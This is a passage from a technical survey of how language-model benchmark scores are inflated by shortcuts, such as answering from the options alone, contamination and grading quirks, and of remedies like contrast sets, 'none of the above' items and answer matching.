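| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 21.3% | 56.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 37.6% | 58.5% | 62.4% |

DeepSeek's answers almost never contradicted each other, but a quarter of them were wrong. Sakhawat and colleagues used a program to make each model's answers logically consistent with as few changes as possible, and this changed DeepSeek's accuracy on the pairs it had answered by less than 0.1 points.

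The study also tested the rule that gets all the breakfast questions right. Stories usually describe events in the order they happened, and the prompt usually lists them in the same order. When the story, the list or both followed the true order, DeepSeek got 91–92% of before-and-after pairs right. When both reversed it, as in most flashbacks, DeepSeek got 74% right. GPT-6-Luna showed a similar pattern.

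Gemini seems to have relied on the order of events in the list. When the list put the later event first, it got only 37.5% or 23.2% right, depending on the order in the story. A model that favored the answer "before" would also do badly on these pairs, but it would constantly contradict itself by giving that answer in both directions. Gemini contradicted itself on only about a fifth of pairs, so reliance on the list is the better explanation.

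These scores also depend heavily on formatting. The models had to write their answers as one large table, and a single extra symbol made a whole row unusable. DeepSeek lost 40% of its answers this way. With the missing answers counted as wrong, its accuracy was 45.2%, well below the 60.7% for always answering "before". A program that tolerated more formatting errors recovered many of the lost answers and raised DeepSeek's accuracy to about the level of always answering "before". The five models are also cheap (the whole experiment cost less than nine dollars), so the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

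GPT-5 and Claude models also have trouble with another kind of altered question, one that confidently states something false. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), which tests how well models understand documents that change over time, includes such questions. No model got more than 27.62% of them right, because the models tended to accept the false statement. The best score on its multiple-choice questions about time was 91.88%.

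Another way to look for shortcuts is to train a model on one benchmark and test it on another meant to measure the same ability. *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) did this with six models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and two benchmarks, Test of Time and TRAM. Each benchmark has one part on calculating with dates and another on how events relate in time. Training on one part raised scores on that part by 6.8 to 23.1 points, but changed scores on the corresponding part of the other benchmark by between −3.2 and +1.1 points.

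This result would be expected if the models had learned patterns specific to one dataset. But TRAM is multiple choice and Test of Time requires free-form answers, so some of the training may have taught the models to handle one format. Abbood and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the abilities needed to answer questions in nine datasets, including TimeQA and TimeDial. They conclude that the benchmarks mostly reward models for remembering how time typically works. That is a problem for a test of reasoning, but much less of one for TimeDial, where most questions are about common knowledge.

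## Large language models given only the answer options

Gopher and other large models could pick the correct ending for many HellaSwag questions without seeing the beginning, although they had never trained on the benchmark. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) investigated how such models do this in *Artifacts or Abduction*. They tested Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, Falcon with 40 billion, Mixtral, and Microsoft's much smaller Phi-2. The benchmarks were HellaSwag, the harder part of ARC, and MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Each model saw 5 to 25 solved examples, each with four options and the correct letter but no question, then chose a letter for a new set of options.

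The model beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was 33 points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it got 58.5% right.

Like RoBERTa in the earlier experiments, T5 trained on the options alone did well on HellaSwag (72.1%) but stayed close to the baseline on ARC. On ARC, the large models were therefore probably using something they had learned in pretraining.

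### Memory, comparison and guessing the question

One possible explanation is that the models had seen the test questions and answers in their pretraining text. Balepur and colleagues tested this by giving them the questions with all four options replaced by the right answer, with blank options, or with no options. In each version, a model could name the right letter only by remembering it. The models beat the baseline in only one case, by a small margin.

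This is better evidence against memorised answer letters than against memorised answer text. For example, one ARC question asks what scientists find where a large meteoroid has hit the ground, and the answer is "bowl-shaped craters". A model that had memorised those words would still fail all three versions because, unlike the options-only prompt, none of them lets it match the words to one letter.

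A second explanation is that the models compare the options. A model might distrust any option containing "always", which it can do one option at a time. But to notice that three options are odd numbers and the fourth is even, it has to see all four. The researchers therefore showed the models single options and asked whether each was correct. They converted the replies into a score for each item:

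- 1/*k* if the model accepted *k* options, including the right one;
- 0 if it accepted only wrong options;
- 1/4 if it rejected all four.

On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse when they saw one option at a time than when they saw all the options together. On HellaSwag, Llama 2 also did worse with one ending at a time, but Mixtral and Phi-2 did better. The researchers left out Falcon because it did so badly on single options. They conclude that judgements of single options don't fully explain the options-only scores, and that models also use relations among the options.

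However, the conversion loses information. Suppose a model gives the right option a 70% chance of being correct and each of the others 60%. It accepts all four and scores 1/4, even though it rated the right option highest. Some of the gap may come from this yes-or-no format. Llama 2's score on single options also rose on all three benchmarks when it gave its most probable reply each time instead of a randomly sampled one, though a gap remained.

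The third explanation is that models infer the missing question from the options. To test this, researchers had a model write a question to fit the options and then answer it in a separate prompt. On ARC and MMLU, the model scored about as well as it did with the options alone. Replacing its question with a random one from the same benchmark lowered the score in 11 of 12 cases, so the guessed questions did contain useful information.

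The researchers then read some of Llama 2's guesses on ARC. For 43 of 50 items it had answered correctly, the model guessed a question that one of the options could answer, and 18 of those questions (42%) meant the same as the original. Among 50 items it had answered wrongly, no guess meant the same as the original. This difference is mostly to be expected, since a model that guesses the right question will usually answer it correctly. In a separate, more informative sample of 100 items, 28 guesses matched the original question, which would be very unlikely to happen by luck.

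When the guessed question was answerable but didn't match the original, a person answering it would have chosen the right option 29.3% of the time. Balepur and colleagues take this as a sign that even wrong guesses tend to be relevant. But there were only 57 such items, so the difference from the 25% expected from random guessing could easily be chance.

### An apple core among the containers

One ARC question asks which of four discarded items will decay fastest: a glass bottle, a metal can, a plastic bottle or an apple core. Given only the options, Mixtral guessed that the question was which item is most likely to be biodegradable, and chose the apple core.

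A person could reach the same answer by guessing what the question is about. All four options are common rubbish, and presumably only one is correct. Glass, metal and plastic last for a long time, while an apple core rots, so the question is probably about decay. This inference uses some of the knowledge that the question was written to test. A person could also get the right answer without any science, by choosing the apple core because it is the only option that isn't a container.

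If the question were which item could be melted down to make a window, the answer would be the glass bottle. A model would still choose the apple core if it picked the odd one out, or if it guessed a question from the options and ignored the actual one.

Guessing the question from the answer options is a form of reasoning, and probably the best method available when the question is hidden. It becomes a shortcut if a model still relies on it when the question is given, because success then depends on the options happening to reveal the question. An options-only test can't show whether a model relies on such guesses when it has the question.

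The method also fails easily, even when the model guesses the topic correctly. Given the options aluminium, copper, plastic and water, Llama 2 guessed that the question was which material conducts electricity best, and chose copper. The actual question was which is least likely to let electricity flow.

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) try to automatically separate correct answers that rely on shortcuts from those that rely on inferring the question. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 see only the options, choose an answer and guess the question. A language model then judges whether the guess matches the real question. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the models answer it correctly but their guess doesn't match. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, this rule cuts the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%.

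The true share could be higher. A model may choose an option because of some cue and then write a question to fit it. The same study found 47% of the sampled TruthfulQA items online, so some of the matching questions may have come from memory.

### Pairing existing questions into a contrast set

*Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tests whether models still rely on the options when they can see the question. The test requires pairs of questions with the same options but different answers. Because writing good pairs is slow, Balepur and Rudinger searched for them among 7,611 existing questions from six commonsense and science benchmarks.

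Suppose one question has the answer "rain" and lists "the sun" among its distractors, while another has the answer "the sun" and lists "rainfall" among its distractors. Both questions can then use the options "the sun" and "the rain". Each option is right once and wrong once, as with the mirrored items in Balanced COPA, so seeing only the options doesn't help a model choose. The distractors should also be plausible, because somebody had already used each one as a wrong answer to a similar question.

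The search works as follows:

1. Treat every question as a point in a network.
2. Connect two questions if the right answer to each means the same as a distractor of the other. A program judges this from numerical representations of the answers, with a strict threshold for similarity.
3. Choose as many connections as possible without using any question twice. This is called a maximum matching. If A is connected to B, B to C, and C to D, choosing B–C would leave A and D without partners, whereas A–B and C–D use all four.
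4. Give each matched pair of questions their two right answers as the options.

This produced 410 pairs, or 820 questions. Three doctoral students compared 50 of the questions with versions that had randomly chosen distractors, and all three found the mined distractors significantly more plausible.

Balepur and Rudinger then tested 12 models from six families, including Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. Many beat random guessing on the original benchmarks when given only the answer options. When also given the questions, the models ranked in nearly the same order on the contrast set as on the original benchmarks. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, was 0.88 when the prompt contained five solved examples and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so four pairs swapped places with five examples and three with ten.

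They conclude that none of the models owed its rank mainly to the options. This is true only in a narrow sense, because the test can detect a model that relies on the options much more than its rivals do, but not reliance that all the models share. They also conclude that a model with a high options-only score does not necessarily rely on the options when it is also given the question, which agrees with what Srikanth and Rudinger found when they rewrote premises in natural language inference.

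Suppose model A uses the question on 60% of the contrast set and model B on 40%. Both are always correct when they use the question, and both choose from the options alone on the rest. A will score 60 + 40/2 = 80% and B will score 40 + 60/2 = 70%. A stays ahead of B, as it probably would on the original benchmark, although both ignore a large share of the questions. Counting how often each model gives the same answer to both questions in a pair would reveal that they ignore questions, as it does for Winograd twins, but the researchers compared only accuracy on single questions.

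The contrast set also has a very different make-up from the original collection.

| Benchmark | Share of original questions | Share of contrast set |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 16.0% | 46.0% |
| QASC (school science) | 12.2% | 34.8% |
| ARC | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Social IQa | 25.7% | 6.5% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| PIQA | 24.1% | 0.5% |

The search favours short answers that appear in many questions, and PIQA's long solutions rarely do. Only four of the 820 therefore come from PIQA, where RoBERTa had answered most questions from the options alone. Almost half come from CommonsenseQA, where the options had hardly helped RoBERTa. HellaSwag wasn't in the collection, so the result provides little evidence about the benchmarks where models are most likely to rely on the options.

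Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder Than Questions*, directly measured how much models rely on the answer options in HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU. For each item, they took a model's two highest-scoring options and split the difference between their scores into the part present without the question and the part the question added. The part present without the question was larger in about 20–40% of items when the models saw all the options, and in 50–60% when they scored each option separately as a continuation.

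These figures probably overstate the problem. If the winning option leads by three points, two of which were there without the question, the item counts as driven by the options, even though the question added a point in the same direction and would have led to the same choice by itself. The measure doesn't separate such items from the ones that matter most, where the question shifts the scores toward the other option but not by enough to change the choice.

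### Whether leaked test items are the cause

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, reach a different conclusion about why models can answer from the options alone. They tested 17 open models on six benchmarks, two of them in Chinese. InternLM 2.5, a seven-billion-parameter model, scored 74.9% on HellaSwag when given only the endings and 89.2% when also given the beginnings.

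The researchers examined three possible causes. Shuffling the options barely changed the scores (the average on ARC went from 38.4% to 38.2%), so a preference for certain positions was not the main cause. They then kept each right answer but replaced its distractors with wrong answers to other questions from the same subject. The largest Qwen2 model's score on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%, although the models should still have chosen the right answers if they simply favoured answers that are popular in general.

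The remaining explanation was contamination, meaning that test items had leaked into the training data. To test its effect, Cao and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on test questions from 15 subjects of CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart of MMLU. The model's options-only score rose from 33.3% to 62.9% in those subjects, but only from 32.0% to 34.4% in 15 others. The researchers conclude that contamination is the primary cause of options-only success.

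The experiment shows that contamination can have this effect, but not that it explains the scores of the 17 models, since nobody knows how many test items those models had seen. Replacing the distractors doesn't distinguish memorization from guessing the question from the options, because a model doing either will fail when the options change. For example, an apple core no longer suggests a question about decay when it is listed with three random wrong answers from a science test.

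Some of the evidence also points to learned patterns. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 2 on MMLU, its score rose by 8.8 points in the subjects it hadn't trained on, about a quarter of the 32.3-point rise in the others. T5 reached 72.1% on HellaSwag from the options alone after training on other HellaSwag items, without any leaked answers.

### Newer models on a judges' exam

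In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested more recent models on 11,990 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. One question is about what a person under 14 may do independently. The right option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and one distractor has "various" instead of "minor". Anyone who knows the civil code can recognise the real phrase without seeing the question.

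Ovcharov first filtered the questions with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Haiku answered each question eight times from the options alone, with the options in random order each time, and Ovcharov kept only the questions it got right at most four times. Haiku's options-only score on the remaining 8,128 questions was 20.4%. Other models then answered these questions, also from the options alone.

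A model that prefers one answer position can score above 25% without reading anything, so Ovcharov calculated the accuracy that each model's position preferences would produce on their own. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 92% of the time, and the first option was correct in 29% of questions, so this preference alone would give 28.7% accuracy.

| Model | Options-only score | Expected from position habit | Difference |
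|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

The other 13 models that took no part in the filtering scored at most 3.1 points above what their habits alone would give. So the filter left few shortcuts that most models could use, but it didn't work against the strongest ones, much as HellaSwag's BERT filter failed against RoBERTa and ALBERT. GoldenSwag, the filtered version of HellaSwag, seems to have a similar problem. *BenchMarker* flags shortcuts in 34% of its items, compared with 31% of HellaSwag's.

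Contamination doesn't seem to explain the results on the judges' exam, although the questions and answers had been public since July 2024. Ovcharov hid one distractor from each of about 400 questions and asked the models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close to the wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which suggests that they had seen some of the exam. But when given only the options, they answered those questions no better than the rest.

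The format of the options matters too. The models scored at chance on LEXam, another set of law questions, when given only the options. Its options are phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the hidden question.

### Options-only scores and rankings

Given both the questions and the answer options, GPT-5.6 got 95.8% right on a sample of the filtered judges' questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 74.0%, a lead of 22 points. GPT-5.6 also leads by about 20 points when given only the options. It may know the law well enough to answer the same questions with or without the question text, so these results don't show that the options account for 20 of the 22 points.

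An options-only score also partly measures ability. Models that scored higher on the judges' exam with the questions tended to score higher without them, though Ovcharov notes that two models account for most of this pattern. Marking a model down for a high options-only score could therefore penalise it for knowing more.

Removing the suspect items is another way to check a ranking. *BenchMarker* removed items with shortcuts from 12 benchmarks, and the order of ten models stayed the same. But no model's average score changed by more than half a point, so the order had little chance to change.

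Cao and colleagues removed many more items, and their published figures show larger changes in the rankings. On HellaSwag, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2 model fell from fourth to tenth among the 17 models, and InternLM 2.5 overtook the largest Qwen2 model for first place. On MMLU, the top three models kept their positions and none of the others moved by more than three places.

The HellaSwag changes may partly come from the filter. It shuffled each item's options four times and flagged the item if a model chose the right one at least twice without the question. A model guessing at random would do that on 26% of items. If a flag from any one model was enough to remove an item, as seems to have been the case, 17 models guessing independently would have removed more than 99% of the items. Real models don't guess independently, but the remaining items are still ones on which these models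 tended to choose a wrong option without the question. Qwen2 may have fallen because it had relied on the endings, or because the filter happened to remove more of the items it was good at.

An options-only score can therefore give a reason to doubt a ranking, but it can't show the right order. To find that order, researchers need a test in which the options don't help, such as the same questions without options or a contrast set drawn from the same benchmark. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) removed the options and found that the rankings of several models changed significantly.

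## Taking the options away and grading free answers

A direct way to find out how much a model relies on the options is to ask the same questions without them. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, did this with 27 models and 15 benchmarks, including HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande, MMLU, and tests of mathematics, economics and programming. Some were reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, which always write a chain of thought before they answer.

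The researchers varied whether and when a model saw the options:

| Format | What the model sees | When it reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | The options | After seeing the options |
| Free answer | The question | Before answering, with no options |
| Ordinary multiple choice | The question and the options | After seeing the options |
| Delayed options | The question, and later the options | Before seeing the options |

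They also made versions in which "none of the above" replaces one of the options.

### What the options add

Raman and colleagues define exploitation as the accuracy a model gains from the options beyond what guessing would give it:

E = (A_MC − 1/*k*) − A_FT × (*k* − 1)/*k*

A_MC is the model's accuracy in ordinary multiple choice, A_FT is its accuracy with free answers, and *k* is the number of options. Suppose a model gets 90% right with four options and 60% without them. Its exploitation is (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20, or 20 points. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses at random on the rest would score 60 + 40/4 = 70%. This one scores 90%, so the options gave it 20 points more than guessing would.

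Models with more than about 50 billion parameters gained 30 to 40 points when they saw the options before reasoning. These gains are differences between the two scores, so they include the benefit of guessing, which accounts for 10 of the 30 points in the example. Gains that large are impossible for o3, whose size OpenAI has not published, because it got 77.3% right without options and so could gain at most 22.7 points. Its exploitation on four-option questions could be at most 17 points.

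The formula doesn't show how a model uses the options. It might pick the right answer by its style, work backwards from each option, or recheck its work when its own answer isn't listed. One question from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, asks for the total change in entropy during a particular expansion of nitrogen. Without the options, Google's Gemma 3 answered 2.89 joules per kelvin, which is the change for the gas alone. The total is zero because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. The ten options don't include 2.89, so a model given them has evidence that this answer is wrong.

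Raman and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that models work out a wrong answer and then pick the closest option. This accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. For the three Gemma 3 models, which aren't reasoning models, it accounted for 59% to 86% of these cases.

The options-only format gives clearer evidence of shortcuts. Even the weakest reasoning model scored higher on the options alone than the best of the other models. HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC were the easiest to answer this way. All but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% on PIQA without seeing the goal the solutions were meant to achieve. Gopher, which chose without writing any reasoning, scored about 73%.

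The researchers conclude that multiple choice remained a good proxy for free answers as long as a model reasoned before it saw the options. They could enforce this only for models that can be made to choose an option in a single token. Most reasoning models start reasoning again when the options appear. Choosing in a single token also causes errors, because models sometimes worked out the right answer and then picked a wrong option. To compensate, one of the study's main comparisons counts a question as correct if the model got it right in either the free-answer or the delayed format. The delayed format is therefore probably a better guide to a model's average score than to which questions it can answer.

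### Which questions the comparison leaves out

Raman and colleagues graded free answers with a program that compares numbers and formulas, and they included a question in the free-answer comparison only if the program could process its correct answer. It can process the answer to "What is 15% of 80?" but not the answer to COPA's question about why a man broke his toe. They also removed questions that refer to their options and questions that break off mid-sentence, as many of HellaSwag's do. The gains of 30 to 40 points therefore come mostly from calculations and other questions with short formal answers, and the study doesn't show how large the gain is for commonsense questions.

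Options can also clarify a question. In MC-TACO's question about how long the chairman spoke, the options "30 minutes" and "1 hour" suggest that the question is about his whole speech, not just the quoted remark. Options also show whether the answer should be in minutes or years and how precise it should be. Using this information raises a model's score under the exploitation formula, even though the model has only understood what the question's author meant.

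More recent studies have found smaller gaps, but on different questions. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares choosing an option with computing the answer to the same problem. After correcting for guessing and removing problems with faulty answer keys, it reports a gap of 12 to 27 points. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) used one day's questions about the news and found that removing the options lowered scores by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, 13% for Grok 4, 15% for GPT-5 and 22% for the older GPT-4o mini. The models' ranking stayed much the same.

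Free answers aren't always harder than multiple choice. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six medical cases in both formats. In 10 of the 42 comparisons, the model passed only with a free answer, and in 6 it passed only with options. The paper concludes that neither format is systematically easier, but six cases are too few to settle the matter. Six of the ten free-answer-only passes came from a single case about a patient's neck, and without that case the count would be six to four in favour of multiple choice.

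### Making "none of the above" an option

Another approach keeps the options but sometimes removes the right one. In Raman and colleagues' version, "none of the above" replaces the right answer in one question out of *k* and a wrong answer in the others. A model that always picks "none of the above" therefore scores no better than chance.

When the models saw only the options, this change cut the reasoning models' lead over the other models from 12.6 points to 5.3. Reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time. In their chains of thought, they often treated the item as a trick question.

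With the question visible, reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower in this format than in ordinary multiple choice. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose "none of the above" in 58% of the questions where that was the right answer, and in only 6% of the others. The researchers say that most reasoning models follow this pattern, but some of their figures don't fit it. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, chose "none of the above" in 36% of the questions where that was the right answer, and 79% of all its "none of the above" answers were wrong. A lower score in this format isn't proof of a shortcut, since ruling out every option is harder than finding the best one.

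*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaced the right answer in every question, which made the test one-sided. The table shows accuracy on MMLU and on UNED-Access, a set of Spanish university entrance questions that has never been public.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, replaced | UNED-Access, original | UNED-Access, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 93% | 79% |
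| DeepSeek R1, 70 billion | 72% | 60% | 77% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 89% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 68% | 10% |

Memorised test items can explain only a small part of the drops, although Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret them as a sign that models recall answers they have seen before. On average the models lost 50% of their accuracy on the private questions, nearly as much as the 57% they lost on MMLU. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is also far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must have been avoiding the new option. The researchers suggest this too, since "none of the above" is usually wrong in real exams.

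Although o3-mini answered more of the altered questions correctly on both tests, they also suggest that DeepSeek R1 may reason better, since it lost a smaller share of its accuracy.

*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that accuracy fell from 63.2% to 28.5% when "none of the above" was the right answer, and that fine-tuning raised it to 57.7%. Unless fine-tuning merely taught the models to pick that option more often, most of the drop came from their unfamiliarity with the format.

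The result also depends heavily on which wrong options are offered. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models on questions where "none of the above" was the only right option. The models chose it 93–100% of the time when the other options came from unrelated questions. When the wrong options were the question's own, they chose it 79–88% of the time on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, but only 7–37% of the time on a set of cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

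This format works badly for many commonsense questions. If "none of the above" replaces "She was in a good mood" in COPA's question about the woman who hummed to herself, a person could still reasonably choose "She was nervous", because some people hum when they are nervous. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), which also uses questions where "none" can be right, tries to prevent this by having a model check whether any other candidate is fully correct. AddNone, the training method tried on HellaSwag, has no such check.

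### Harder distractors

MMLU-Pro's makers tried to make MMLU harder by adding distractors, many of them written by GPT-4 Turbo. To compare tests with different numbers of options, Raman and colleagues rescale the options-only accuracy A so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1:

(*k* × A − 1) ÷ (*k* − 1)

By this measure, most models did worse on MMLU-Pro's options than on MMLU's, but the two Mistral models did better. Reasoning models did better on MMLU-Pro's options than the other models did on MMLU's.

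A model trained to find the cues benefits even more from the added distractors. One such cue is in the entropy question, where the right answer is the only option without a unit. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reports that a small Qwen model, fine-tuned on the options alone, scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, or 0.19 and 0.34 when rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. A model trained the same way scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, the subset meant to fix HellaSwag's problems.

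### Matching "90 minutes" with "1.5 hours"

Without options, a benchmark needs a way to decide whether a free answer is right. The easiest method is to compare strings. Suppose the reference answer to a question about a film's length is "1.5 hours". The table shows how four answers would score on exact match, which here requires identical text, and on F1 calculated over shared words.

| Free answer | Exact match | F1 | Actually right? |
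|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| about 1.5 hours | 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 90 minutes | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 15 hours | 0 | 0.5 | No |

If the reference answer is "1.5 hours", F1 gives a higher score to "15 hours" than to "90 minutes", because "15 hours" shares the word "hours" with the reference. Grading programs also commonly delete punctuation before comparing answers. If they delete the decimal point too, "1.5" becomes "15", and the wrong answer gets full marks.

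A program can grade answers about time by first converting the text to numbers. Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025), in *Time to Revisit Exact Match*, collected 3,434 questions whose answers are dates or durations and recorded the unit and format each answer should have. The program can then tell a near miss from an absurd answer. Llama 3.3, for instance, made an arithmetic mistake and answered that the Ingenuity helicopter took 0.057 days to reach Mars, when the expected answer was 418. The models' most common error was to be off by one, which may not be an error, because two ages can be correct when a question gives only a person's birth year.

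Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, define what a grader should look for. A free answer is equivalent to the reference if, given the question and its context, it:

- contains at least the same relevant information;
- adds nothing misleading and no excessive detail.

The relation works in only one direction. If the reference is "infrequent rain", the answer "rain" loses essential information, but an answer that adds useful detail can still get full credit. One of their examples has the same form as the film question. The reference gives a sea-level rise of "50–140 cm" and the answer gives "0.5–1.4 m", which F1 scores as zero.

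When model answers didn't exactly match the reference answers, human raters judged 55% of them equivalent. Bulian and colleagues trained BERT on these ratings to produce a grader, BEM, which agreed with the raters on about 90% of new cases, compared with 76% for F1. BEM learned from examples and has no rule for converting units, so it could miss an unusual conversion. It also tends to accept extra details, such as a more precise date, even when the answering model has made them up. Equivalence can also depend on the current date, since "4 months ago" means the same as "February 2022" only in June 2022.

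### Comparing an answer with a reference

A language model can now compare a free answer with the reference answer. In answer matching, one model answers the question without options, and a second model receives the question, the answer and the reference and decides whether the two answers match. The second model only has to recognise equivalent answers, such as "90 minutes" and "an hour and a half", so it doesn't need to be able to solve the problem.

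*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* measures agreement with correct grading by Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each mark half the answers correct, they will agree 50% of the time by chance. If they agree on 85%, π is (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.7. The table shows π for several ways of testing a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics problems, where a program can check the free answers.

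| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 grading without the reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Choosing the option with the highest probability | 0.07 |

Qwen scored about 50% on average when each option was judged separately and 52% under answer matching. But the π of only 0.43 shows that the two methods often gave it credit for different problems. Similar averages therefore don't show that two methods measure the same ability.

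The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice, because the model has to answer each problem again, whereas the matcher grades the same free answers as the program that determines the truth. Models don't always get the same problem right twice, so a second set of free answers would probably also have a π below 0.97. Having Qwen answer everything twice without options would show how much of the gap comes from this inconsistency. Inconsistency can't explain the whole gap, because 85% of the disagreements were problems that Qwen got right with options and wrong without them.

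The researchers also graded about 800 free answers by hand on each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and the hardest part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Graders without a reference answer did worse, mainly because they accepted wrong answers. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when given options.

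These results apply only to questions that have one right answer and make sense without their options. A model first discarded more than half of MMLU-Pro, and further selection kept 493 of 800 questions sampled from the rest. In GPQA, 126 of 198 questions were kept. Many questions were lost in law, history and psychology, and fewer in subjects with numerical answers. Commonsense questions resemble those that were removed.

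The matcher might also wrongly accept a vague answer or several answers at once, such as "between one and three hours, probably 90 minutes". The researchers didn't test this. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, because it would be suspicious if a model did well only with the matcher.

A gap between multiple-choice and free-answer scores can come partly from the grading. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) used a model to rate free answers about videos from 0 to 100. On a typical test, about 80% of the answers got partial credit, a rating between 0 and 100, so the score depended on the cutoff for a correct answer. A stricter cutoff made the advantage of multiple choice look larger. The paper also used the text of the right option as the reference, which can penalise a model for describing the right event in other words.

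### Questions with many good answers

Even a perfect matcher needs a suitable reference. If the reference for the question about the chairman's speech is "30 minutes", a matcher should reject "45 minutes", which is just as sensible an answer but isn't equivalent to the reference.

To grade free answers, *ProtoQA* (Boratko, Li and colleagues, 2020) collected many reference answers for each question. It took its format from the American game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess the most popular answers to a survey. The researchers put each of their 154 new questions to 100 crowd workers, and experts sorted the answers into groups. When one question asked for something people usually do before they leave the house for work, 43 answers were about showering or cleaning and 30 mentioned breakfast.

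A model gives a ranked list of answers. When an answer matches a group, the model earns one point for each person in that group, but each group counts only once. The score is a percentage of the most the model could have earned with that many answers. With two answers, "grab a shower" and "eggs and coffee" earn 43 + 30 = 73 points, or 100%. "Grab a shower" and "wash" earn only 43 points, or 59%, because both belong to the same group.

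A program still has to match each answer to a group, and the choice of program changes the results. The scores in the table count only the first answer. WordNet is a dictionary of related words, and the question-answering model searches online discussions for answers.

| Matching method | Question-answering model | GPT-2 | GPT-2, fine-tuned | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 2.1 | 5.6 | 29.4 | 78.4 |
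| Synonyms from WordNet | 3.4 | 6.2 | 36.4 | 78.4 |
| Similarity according to RoBERTa | 49.1 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 81.2 |

Under RoBERTa's more generous matching, the question-answering model overtakes GPT-2, and the human lead over the fine-tuned model shrinks from 49 points to 26. People's scores hardly change, probably because they usually use the same words as the other people surveyed. Boratko and colleagues recommend WordNet, whose matches were almost always right. But it found only 58% of the matches human annotators found, so it underestimates models that word their answers unusually. RoBERTa found 66%, but about a quarter of its matches were wrong.

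The scoring also does not show whether an unpopular answer is wrong. A sensible answer that none of the 100 workers gave gets no points, and all the workers were in the United States. *CommonGen* (2019) avoids lists of acceptable answers by asking models to write sentences about everyday situations under set constraints. These sentences are hard to judge, since models often wrote grammatical ones that described implausible scenes.

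Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024), in *Every Answer Matters*, compare the whole distribution of a model's answers with people's. Some of their questions are about time, such as when somebody would put cheese on a pizza, with answers like "lunch time" and "dinner time". They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = sum over groups of [*p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)]

Here *p* is the share of people's answers that fall in a group, and *q* is the share of the model's answers that do. Suppose 60% of people say dinner and 40% say lunch. A model with the same split has a divergence of 0, while one that answers dinner 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31, even though each of its answers is reasonable. The measure therefore tests how closely a model matches the variation in people's answers, which is a different skill from giving a good answer.

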